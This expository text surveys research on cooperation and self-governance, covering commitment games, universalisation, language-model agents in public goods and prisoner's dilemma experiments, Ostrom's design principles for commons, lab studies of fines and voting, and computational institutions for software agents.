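|---|---|---|
| Government may compensate, citizen on the plateau | 365 | Below 333 |
| Government may compensate, citizen on the plain | Above 365 | 333 |
| Government can't compensate, citizen on the plateau | 365 | 365 |
| Government can't compensate, citizen on the plain | 333 | 333 |

Once the government can't compensate, each citizen does best on the plateau whatever the other does. They need no norm, sanctions or concern for each other to choose it, and total welfare rises from 666 to 730.

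An ordinary promise might not achieve this. After a flood, a government that cares about total welfare has a good reason to break its promise, and citizens who foresee this will not believe it. A commitment is credible if others can see that whoever made it will be unable or unwilling to break it later. Klein argues that a government may serve its citizens better by restricting its own future choices.

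Citizens need not be certain, however. Suppose a citizen living alone on the plain gets 397 if the government compensates flood victims and 333 if it doesn't, while living on the plateau gives 365. If the other citizen lives on the plateau, moving to the plain is worthwhile only if the chance of compensation is above 50%, because at 50% the expected payoff on the plain is also 365.

### Expectations written as rules

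Sengupta and colleagues gave their simulated citizens explicit expectations, which they define as beliefs about the future that an agent has an interest in monitoring. The program stores each expectation as a rule with a condition. When the condition becomes true, the expectation becomes active, and the program can check whether the expected event happens. The simulation works as follows:

1. **The government commits itself or doesn't.** If it gives up its power to compensate, the program stores the rule "if a citizen suffers flood damage, that citizen will receive no compensation".
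2. **Citizens identify the game.** Each citizen checks whether this rule exists. If it does, the citizen selects the game in the bottom half of the table, and otherwise the one in the top half.
3. **Citizens form expectations about one another.** The program takes the Nash equilibrium of the selected game and stores it as a second rule, such as "when it is time to choose a home, citizens will choose the plateau". Each citizen then picks the location that it expects most citizens to choose.
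4. **A flood may follow.** If it damages a house, the condition of the first rule is true, and the program expects that no compensation will be paid to its owner.

If the government pays anyway, the program can record a violation. Citizens could then conclude that they are in the game with compensation, replace their expectation about where others will live, and move to the plain in the next round. Sengupta and colleagues describe this kind of revision, but their simulation doesn't use it. Citizens would also need a way to decide how much to infer from one violation, since it might be a single exception.

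The simulated citizens chose the plateau when the government had committed itself and the plain when it hadn't. The designers supplied both games and their equilibria, so the citizens only had to check for one rule and look up the matching answer. The simulation shows how a public commitment can influence choices through expectations, but not that agents could discover an unfamiliar game for themselves.

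Following the majority could also mislead the simulated citizens. In the game without compensation, a citizen who expects everyone else to live on the plain still does better on the plateau, but the simulated citizens would join the others on the plain. The researchers suggest that future agents could learn their expectations from experience or from other agents' advice.

They also outline how agents could use team reasoning, in which each member asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". Two citizens who see themselves as a team would both choose the plateau, even if the government might compensate them, because choosing it together gives the team 730. The payoffs haven't changed, but the citizens no longer treat each other's choices as outside their control. Each still has to trust that the other is also thinking as a team member.

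### "What if everybody did that?"

A person can also think about the whole group's behaviour without feeling part of a team. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied universalisation, judging an action by what would happen if everybody felt free to do it. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related research, compares universalisation to working out what everyone could agree to.

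The words "felt free" are important. If everybody became a dentist, society would collapse, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong, because everybody is already free to become one and few people want to.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches more fish. Fewer than three people can use it without harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. One of them, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will, so his using it won't harm the lake. In one version of the story, the other 19 aren't interested in the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. In the first version, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% in the second, although the consequences were the same.

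Participants might have thought that the 19 people who held back were following a norm. In another experiment, the neighbours always refused the hook out of a personal commitment to traditional fishing. John's action was accepted by 51% of participants when more than five users would have destroyed the fish stock, and by 93% when no number of users could have harmed it.

But many people don't reason this way. When participants judged the same story with different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's action, 18% never did, and 27% became much less accepting around the number at which the fish would be in danger. Children aged 4 to 11 judged similar stories, including one about taking stones from a path. Of the 180 who answered both versions, 14% gave the answers that universalisation predicts and 6% gave the opposite ones.

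Universalisation can produce a rule where a group has none, such as "don't use the new hook". In the running example, it leads to the rule that everybody should contribute, but a player who accepts this rule can still gain by breaking it. Levine and colleagues asked people to judge John without having to give anything up themselves, so their results don't show how many would choose not to use the hook.

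*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applied universalisation to language-model agents that harvest a shared resource. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Because they had calculated that amount for the agents, any improvement could have come from knowing how much was safe to take rather than from asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Giving some agents only the safe amount and others only the question would separate the two effects.

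*Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes a project in which Levine and Michael Muthukrishna plan to measure how reliably AI agents reason about rules and agreements. It cites a 2026 study of four leading models by Tennant and colleagues, in which reordering the same considerations changed up to 22% of moral judgements, depending on the model. An agent this sensitive to order might reach different rules from the same considerations.

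### Does understanding lead to cooperation?

It is tempting to think that agents will cooperate once they understand a social dilemma well enough. For that to happen, an agent must:

- work out the payoffs from the actual rules;
- see that everyone would be better off if all cooperated;
- expect enough of the others to cooperate;
- prefer to cooperate even though withholding would earn it more;
- act on its conclusion.

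Better reasoning most directly helps players understand the payoffs. That can be enough in a coordination game, where players who know what to expect have no reason to deviate. But it doesn't make players prefer to cooperate. In a single round of the running example, a player who understands the game perfectly but cares only about tokens will withhold.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents based on the same model played a 15-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. At the start of every round, each agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. The instructions didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

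| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

An o1-mini agent wrote that, without sanctions, giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. That is correct for a single round, but o1-mini agents averaged 39.8 tokens a round, while Llama agents averaged 46.8.

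These results don't establish that reasoning causes free riding. On average, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, although the researchers ran the high-effort version and o1-preview only once each. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so the difference may partly reflect how one company trained its models.

Later evidence supports that possibility. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and depended more on who had made the model than on its reasoning ability. The closest comparison is between versions of the same model with and without a thinking mode. Thinking made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both versions, or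 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without. The full range is harder to interpret because the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played one another.

### Reasoning about the other players

Even a cooperative agent needs to predict well what the others will do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to measure how many steps ahead they think. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects others to choose at random, for an average of 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everybody to think that far should pick 22, and so on down to zero, the equilibrium. People's picks average about 37.

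Larger models generally picked lower numbers, which suggests more steps of reasoning, but the largest chose 44.4 every time. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from the top of the range instead of the middle.

In a public goods game, the larger models behaved more like conditional cooperators. For each extra token that others gave on average, the largest gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more, while a much smaller model gave 0.1 to 0.2 more. Greater depth went with more responsiveness to others, not just more free riding.

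Over ten rounds, however, the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, while people's fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but it almost never gave less in a final round that the instructions clearly identified. The study concludes that these models choose a response to suit the type of game and then keep to it, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end.

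The steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because agents that already expect what the others give have nothing to update. The absence of a drop in the last round is stronger evidence, but not all models show it. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, which could mean that it valued cooperation for its own sake or that it didn't apply this kind of reasoning.

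### Knowing the answer without acting on it

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what they know about a game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a probability p that everyone loses what they have kept. If all six contribute their fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain, while if nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half, and if p is zero, contributing helps nobody.

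Four of the five models nevertheless paid when there was no risk. Each model played with copies of itself, and the table shows the average total each player paid. In the last three columns, the instructions used neutral wording and stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
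|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little. When the goal was also stated, most models stopped making payments that gained them nothing, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and its fair share when the risk was high.

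The researchers also asked the models, outside the game, whether reaching the target together or paying nothing would leave a player with more on average. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. But in the game, they paid about the same at low and high risk.

An agent that strongly dislikes risk could reasonably answer this way and still pay when the risk is 10%. But neither caution nor concern for the group explains paying when there is no risk. The models seem to pay an equal share out of habit, which looks like good judgement whenever that is the right amount. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target every time under the original instructions, and that result alone would have suggested that they understood the game.

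### Recognising a textbook game

Critics of the naming game objected that its agents might be repeating published research. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game could do the same. It might defect, as game theory textbooks recommend, or cooperate as people do in experiments.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models from 2024 play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. When the models had to name an action without reasoning first, the three larger ones cooperated in every round. They still did so after the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled its payoffs, but not after neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the models had apparently been responding to the words. All three defected more when they reasoned step by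 step.

Testing the models on games with neutral labels and random payoffs didn't reveal any underlying expertise in game theory either. Across 48 such games, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42% and the worst in none.

A more direct test is to change a familiar game so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. The responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer, instead of the usual nothing, and so should have refused any offer below 40.

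Of 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold for rejecting offers where the new payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Another rejected low offers only in the altered game, but its threshold there matched the one people usually apply in the ordinary game. Reasoning may help a model respond to the payoffs it faces, but this evidence comes from one model that completed only part of the tests.

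Recognising the game could also affect the free riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed. When they rewrote their instructions as a story about a community project, o1-mini's share of very low contributions fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama still gave almost everything. In separate runs with multipliers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5, Llama gave about 94% of its tokens each time, while o1-mini gave 20%, 27% and 7%. Neither model consistently gave more when contributions produced more for the group, though they ran each altered version only once.

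Other models do respond to the multiplier. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0 cooperated more as the multiplier rose from 1.1 to 2.9. But their cooperation collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English, even though the payoffs were the same.

A change to the running example can test an agent's understanding separately from its motives. The experimenter would keep the usual description of a public goods game but divide the pot in proportion to contributions. An agent should then contribute all 100 tokens whether it wants tokens for itself or wants the group to do well. An agent that follows remembered textbook advice to free ride would contribute nothing, and one that imitates people in published experiments might contribute about half.

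## How human groups change their own rules

Players who notice that the equal split of the pot is only a rule can try to replace it, but they need a way to agree on a new rule and make it work. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how communities do this. They build institutions, which are sets of shared rules that determine who may do what, with what consequences, and how members can change the rules.

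### Rules about making rules

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, separates three levels of rules. In the running example they might look like this:

- **Operational rules** govern everyday choices. Each player may contribute up to 100 tokens, and all four share the pot equally.
- **Collective-choice rules** govern how members change the operational rules. Three votes out of four are enough to introduce a fine.
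- **Constitutional rules** govern who takes part in such decisions and how members set the collective-choice rules. Every player has one vote, and only a unanimous group can change the majority required.

Ostrom first hoped to find particular operational rules that worked everywhere. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), she describes why she gave up. Her team had found 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about how users may harvest it, and the ones that went with success varied from place to place. She looked instead for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. Four of them concern how rules are made and whom they suit:

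- Most people affected by the rules can take part in making and changing them.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more also bear more of the costs.
- Where a resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation govern it, from local to regional.

The other principles cover boundaries, monitoring, penalties that start low, and cheap ways to settle disputes. A 2009 review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles. But these are case studies, and existing trust among members may make it easier for a community both to hold meetings and to look after its forest.

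Irrigation in Nepal is one of the best-studied cases. Farmers at the head of a canal can take so much water that little reaches those at the tail. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) describes the different ways communities have dealt with this. Some rotate access by season, crop, farmer or day of the week. Some employ a monitor, who may receive a fixed fee, a share of the harvest or the penalties collected. In one arrangement, the farmers take turns as monitor, and the monitor may use an extra field that gets enough water only if everyone upstream has obeyed the rules, so a monitor who ignores violations loses that field's crop.

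Farmers who run their own irrigation systems meet every year, choose their monitors and penalise anyone who breaks the rules. Ostrom reports that these systems were in better repair than government-run ones, grew more crops and delivered more water to farms at the end of the canals, even after her colleague Wai Fung Lam controlled for environmental differences. Later work covering 229 systems confirmed that the farmers' systems performed better, even though many are built of mud, rocks and timber while the government systems have concrete and iron headworks.

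### Turning one game into another

A new operational rule can change which choice is best. In the running example, withholding a token gains a player 0.625 tokens. If a player expects to lose more than 0.625 in fines for each token withheld, contributing everything becomes the best choice. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that somebody collects it. The table shows a player's payoff when the fine is one token for each token withheld and the money leaves the game:

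| | Other three contribute | Other three withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | 150 | 37.5 |
| Player withholds, no fine | 212.5 | 100 |
| Player withholds, 50% chance of the fine | 162.5 | 50 |
| Player withholds, certain fine | 112.5 | 0 |

With a certain fine, contributing is better in both columns, so the players no longer face a dilemma and don't need to trust one another. With a 50% chance of a fine, the expected fine is only 0.5 tokens for each token withheld, so withholding still pays. The chance has to be above 62.5% to make contributing the better choice. If the fines were shared equally among all four players, a violator would get a quarter back, so even a certain fine would have to be at least 0.84 tokens for each token withheld.

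Frey and colleagues treat policy-making as a game whose outcome is another game. When the four players vote on the fine, they choose between the rows of this table, so each has to predict how the others will behave with and without the fine.

Group members also have to predict whether anyone will enforce a rule. If no one expects to lose tokens for breaking a written rule, the rule doesn't change the payoffs. Ostrom (1998) gives a large-scale example in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised land and water that villagers had managed. The villagers' own rules lost their legal standing, but the governments lacked the money and staff to monitor the new ones, so in practice anyone could take from resources the state officially owned.

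An experiment in rural Colombia, which Ostrom describes in her Nobel lecture, shows the same weakness. Villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages they could talk between rounds. In five others the experimenters announced a limit, set at the best level for the group, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection and a penalty for anyone over it. The villagers with the official limit harvested more than those who could only talk. In the running example, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection, the fine would have to be more than 10 tokens for each token withheld to deter withholding. A player caught withholding all 100 would owe over 1,000 tokens but have at most 212.5.

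Better inspection costs money. Suppose an inspector who catches every violation costs the group 80 tokens a round. If the four players share the bill, each ends with 130 tokens instead of the 100 they get when nobody contributes. But if the other three pay it, the fourth ends with 150. No selfish player would pay the whole bill either, because the fine raises each player's earnings by only 50. Ostrom calls this a second-level dilemma, and it also applies to the time members spend working out the rules. Peer punishment has a similar problem, because players can leave it to others. The group could make payment compulsory, but somebody would then have to enforce payment.

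### Talking, fining and agreeing

If members were as selfish as this reasoning assumes, they would never design a rule or pay to enforce it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether that is true. Eight players each divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return fell as more people used it. The group did best by putting 36 tokens into the resource altogether, while selfish players would put in 64. Players saw the total after each round. In the harder version, each had 25 tokens, enough to do a lot of damage. The table shows average returns as a percentage of the maximum, before and after subtracting fines and the fees players paid to impose them:

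| What players could do | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except invest | −3% | – |
| Fine one another | 39% | No gain |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines | 93% | 90% |

In an easier version of the game, with ten tokens each, talking alone raised returns from 37% of the maximum to nearly 100%, although in theory it should have made no difference because nobody could enforce a promise. Players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. They couldn't tell who had broken an agreement, but a complaint such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often got the culprit to comply again.

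Fines were wasteful when players had not discussed them first. Players fined each other far more than theory predicts, mostly for heavy use of the shared resource but sometimes in revenge, as in the public goods experiments. After a discussion, everyone understood the purpose of a fine.

The last row comes from experienced players who returned and could decide as a group whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups agreed on a plan, with fines between 10 cents and a dollar, and broke it only 4% of the time. The two groups that didn't agree on a plan earned 56% of the maximum. The second-level dilemma therefore didn't stop most groups from making rules. But the comparison can't show whether choosing a rule makes people more willing to follow it, because there were only six groups and the two without a plan may already have contained less cooperative people.

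### Does it matter who chose the rule?

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way around this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, who played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. The students then voted on a fine that would reduce the lone defector's 60 points to 48. The majority decided in some groups, while in others the computer ignored the votes, decided at random and told the students it had done so.

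In the next round, the share of students who cooperated under the fine was:

| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row mixes two effects, because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. Comparing only students who voted the same way removes that difference, and supporters still cooperated much more when the vote had decided the rule. After adjusting for how students voted, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer did.

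The fine turned the dilemma into a coordination game, in which cooperating earned more only if the partner was at least 94% likely to cooperate too. Even the supporters' 82% cooperation rate falls short of that. Students who cooperated must have been very confident in their partners or have cared about more than points. Dal Bó and colleagues report that the effect isn't explained by the information in a successful vote, which might have made students confident by showing that others were willing to cooperate.

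Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the situation. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the result in the same data with a different statistical method, but finds no such effect in a task where people's pay depended only on their own effort. That would make sense if voting for a rule mainly changes how people expect to treat one another. However, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* reports that in an experiment where people did share a resource, choosing the rules rather than having them imposed made no significant difference to the outcome.

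### Moving to a group with other rules

People who can't change their group's rules may be able to join another group. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested what happens when they can, and Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Twelve people played 30 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Before each round, everyone chose between a community where members could pay to reward or punish one another and one where they couldn't. Everyone could see what people in both communities had contributed and earned. The table gives the original results and those from three of the seven new laboratories:

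| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings, with and without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 and 41.2 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 and 41.4 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 and 41.3 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, people with sanctions did not earn significantly more than those without, and in Oxford fewer of them had moved. The original participants were reluctant to accept sanctions at first, but in the new laboratories between 53% and 69% of participants chose them at once.

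In every laboratory, members of the community with sanctions earned less in the first round, because rewarding and punishing cost tokens before contributions had risen. People who judged the two sets of rules by the first few rounds would have picked the wrong one. Participants could correct this mistake because they played 30 rounds, could compare earnings throughout, and could move without persuading anyone else. People in a fishing village who want a new rule can rarely move to another lake to get it.

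The kind of sanction also affects which community people choose. Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch (2020), in *When to Leave Carrots for Sticks*, offered a choice between a community with rewards and one with punishment. Most people started with rewards, although punishment sustains cooperation better. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) adds a chance for members to agree on how much people should contribute. Groups that had this chance soon cooperated without much punishment. In groups that lacked it, punishment by peers worked less well, and people preferred to elect a judge. As in Ostrom's laboratory, a system of penalties helped people much more when they had agreed on what the penalties were for.

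### Selfish players in search of a better game

Fairness can spread even among players who don't care about it, if they can change the game they are in. In *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, Frey and Atkisson (2020) model a small group that keeps moving from one game to another its members like better, until they reach a game they prefer to all the alternatives. Each game has two players, who each rank its four possible outcomes from best to worst. Players judge a game partly by how stable its outcome is and how much they can expect to get.

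The fine in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment is one such move. Before it, a player earned the most by exploiting a cooperator (60 points) and the second most through mutual cooperation (50). The fine reversed this order by cutting the reward for exploitation to 48. A purely selfish player could want this change, because it makes an outcome worth 50 points stable, when previously the only stable outcome was worth 40. The other player gains just as much, although nobody intended that.

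Frey and Atkisson found that self-interested agents who can change the game they are playing often end up in win–win games. Such games made up a quarter of all the games considered, but half of those in which the agents stopped making changes. Features that benefit one player tend to occur in games that also benefit the other. Under other assumptions about the agents' preferences, however, the share of win–win games among those where they ended up ranged from none to all.

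### Choosing the wrong rules

The agents in this model can tell which game suits them better, but people often can't. In *Reasoning within and between collective action problems*, Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2025) studied 1,101 people who played online games and chose between sets of rules. In the first game, players took ferries between virtual islands to collect coins, competing with three computer-controlled players. The researchers could switch on three rules: players shared half their coins, paid a tax of two coins a ride to make the ferries faster, and rated each ferry for later passengers.

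In the first experiment, 193 people each played four turns under one set of rules and four under another, then chose one of the two for the last four. Players earned most with all three rules and least with none. Yet only half of those who had tried both of these sets chose the one with all three rules, which is no better than chance. Players also avoided the ferry tax, although it cut the average ride from 15 seconds to five and let them earn more extra coins than they paid. They may have avoided it because they saw two coins disappear on every ride, while the benefit was spread over the time they spent on the islands.

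People seemed to judge a package of rules by averaging their feelings about each rule. Suppose 70% of people would accept one new rule and 70% would accept another. If people added the appeal of the two rules, about 84% should accept both together, but if they averaged it, 70% should. Averaging predicted choices in the first experiment at least as well as adding did.

These results don't show that people always choose badly. The 193 participants were spread over several pairs of rule sets, so the 50% figure is based on few choices, and each person had only a few turns' experience. In a second game, with 771 people, those who could repeatedly join or leave a club with its own rules were more likely to join when its rules paid better. Members also decided after every ride whether to contribute a rating, and these decisions followed earnings even more closely. However, members had chosen to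 join and may have been more attentive than the other players.

Voters also reject useful rules. In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, 47% voted against the fine. Voting against it is not a mistake for someone who expects everyone to defect anyway, but the fine's supporters had higher mathematics scores on average and did better in a test of strategic thinking. Dal Bó's *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions* reports another experiment suggesting that support for efficient rules can depend on how well voters understand their situation.

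Ostrom thought experts might not do much better. Limiting how many people may fish a lake leaves fewer who might break the rules, but also fewer to notice violations or help pay for a guard. She concludes that every new rule is an experiment that may fail, and that many communities trying different rules are more likely to find a good one than a single authority. Suppose any new rule has a 20% chance of improving matters. An authority that imposes one rule everywhere has a 20% chance of success, but if ten villages each try a different rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The other villages benefit only if they hear about the successful rule and can copy it, which is one reason Ostrom wanted larger bodies to collect information and settle disputes between local ones.

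### Five thousand online communities

The video game Minecraft comes close to this kind of parallel search. Anybody can run a server, an online world that other players visit, and most servers start with hardly any rules. Whoever runs the server can install small programs that enforce rules, for example by giving players private storage or recording every change they make. Players have to share limited computing power, and some vandalise what others have built. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, followed such servers for two years and analysed 5,216 of them. They measured success by the number of players who came back at least once a week for a month.

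Most of the game server communities that Frey and Sumner studied failed to grow, and fewer than 5% attracted more than four regular players. Servers designed for more players had more rules and relied more on rules that strengthened the administrator's control. Among the larger servers, those with more rules also tended to have more regular players. A wider variety of rules didn't show the same link once Frey and Sumner accounted for the number of rules.

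Frey and Sumner argue that large communities need more rules because crowding and vandalism get worse as they grow. But an administrator with many loyal players also has more reason to spend time on rules, so success may have produced the rules instead. They also left out servers that closed within a month, which removes many of the worst failures.

These communities govern themselves only in the sense that no outside authority governs them. One administrator makes the rules in each, contrary to Ostrom's principle that most of the people affected should have a say. But players can easily leave, so an administrator who governs badly ends up with an empty server. Villagers who depend on one canal cannot leave as easily, which may be why participation matters more to them.

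### Change without a vote

Groups also change their rules without deciding to. A few people start doing something different and keep at it until the others follow. In an experiment with people, which researchers later compared with groups of language models, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention.

A quarter is enough because people see only a small sample of the group, so some will meet the new word more often than the old one before half the group has switched. Suppose everyone outside the committed minority uses whichever word they met more often in their last five encounters. If 25% of a large group always use the new word, about 10% of the others will by chance have met it at least three times out of five and will switch. That raises the new word's share to about 33%, so more people meet it at least three times. The share then rises to 40%, then to 49%, and soon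 almost everyone has changed. If the committed minority is only 15%, the same process stalls at about 20%. The exact threshold depends on how much people remember and whom they meet.

This works because nobody loses by using the word that others use. A committed minority has a harder task in a social dilemma. Suppose one player in the running example always contributes 100 tokens, and the other three have a norm sensitivity of k = 2, so each contributes only if at least 83% sure that all the others will. Without the committed player, each would need to be about 94% sure that each of the others will contribute. With the committed player, each still needs to be about 91% sure of each of the remaining two. If they aren't, the committed player ends every round with 37.5 tokens while the others get 137.5.

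That player would do better to offer to pay for the inspector. If the others agreed to the fine, all four would contribute, and the player would have 70 tokens left after paying the full 80. The other three would end with 150 each and would have no reason to vote against it.

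## How machine collectives change their own rules

If the rules of their game are written in a program, artificial agents can vote to replace one line with another, and the new rule applies from the next round. Software can also do much of the work that people have to do when they vote for a fine, such as counting the votes, writing down the rule and collecting the money.

### Ostrom's principles as a program

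In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of Ostrom's eight design principles into rules that a computer can run. They had in mind systems such as water networks, electricity grids and cloud computing, where independent software agents share a limited resource and decisions are needed faster than human operators can make them. They wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language for stating what each action changes and when. Software can use these rules to work out what role each agent holds and what it may do at any moment.

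Most agents are ordinary members. A gatekeeper admits newcomers, monitors report how much others take, and a head allocates the resource and declares the results of votes. The rules distinguish the power to do something from permission to do it. Under one setting, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member but has permission only once that member's sanctions reach a set level. An exclusion without permission still takes effect, but it breaks a rule.

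The collective can change seven settings. Five are the methods for admitting members, excluding them, allocating the resource, counting votes and settling disputes. The other two are how often monitors must report and how heavily a member must have been sanctioned before exclusion.

Suppose agents A, B and C share 100 units. C, the head, is first in the queue and asks for 60, then A asks for 50 and B for 30. Under the queue rule, agents receive what they ask for only as long as the running total fits within the pool, so C gets 60 and the others get nothing. The agents can replace this rule as follows:

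1. C opens a ballot on the allocation method.
2. A and B vote for rationing.
3. C closes the ballot and has an obligation to declare rationing the winner.
4. The declaration changes the setting, and the next allocation follows the new rule.

With a ration of 33 units, C and A get 33 each and B gets 30. C loses 27 units by declaring the result honestly, so the procedure depends on C meeting the obligation to do so. If A later takes 50 units anyway, a monitor can report it, and the head can suspend A's power to make requests. A second offence can lead to exclusion.

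Pitt and Diaconescu's *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* describes simulations that added the principles one at a time. The more principles were in force, the better the agents sustained the resource and kept their members. In other simulations, agents voted on how much weight to give competing ideas of fairness, such as equal shares, need and effort. Their allocations could be very unequal in a single round but very equal over many rounds.

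Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from simulations in which they supplied both the rules and the agents. The simulations show that such rules can work, but not that agents would come up with them.

### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

Agents in this system can also vote to change how they count votes. Suppose the four players in the running example have a rule that three votes are enough to change any rule, including this one. Three players could then vote to ban all further rule changes. The ban would be valid under the old rule, even though it forbids what that rule allowed. The philosopher Peter Suber explored this puzzle of self-amendment with Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to its rules.

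Pitt and colleagues avoid the puzzle by arranging the rules in layers, as Ostrom did. Agents vote on the allocation method, and they use a second vote to decide how the first is counted. The method for counting the second vote is fixed, so the agents always know which rules apply to a change. The head is also fixed, so the agents can't remove a bad one.

In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) instead mark each rule as changeable or unchangeable, and suggest that agents agree on separate procedures for switching the mark. How well a rule is protected depends on those procedures. If three of the four players are enough both to remove an "unchangeable" mark and to change the rule, the mark only adds a second vote. If all four must agree to remove it, any one player can block a change that the others need.

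Scott and colleagues also tested whether being able to change a rule helps agents survive. In their simulation, agents shared bicycles and rode in search of boxes of energy. A rule limited how far away a box could be for the riders to consider it, initially to 1,000 units. In one version, agents low on energy proposed raising the limit by 5%, and the others proposed lowering it by 5%. With 2.5 boxes per agent, agents survived for about 80 rounds if they could change the limit and about 40 if they couldn't. With no boxes, they survived for about 20 rounds either way.

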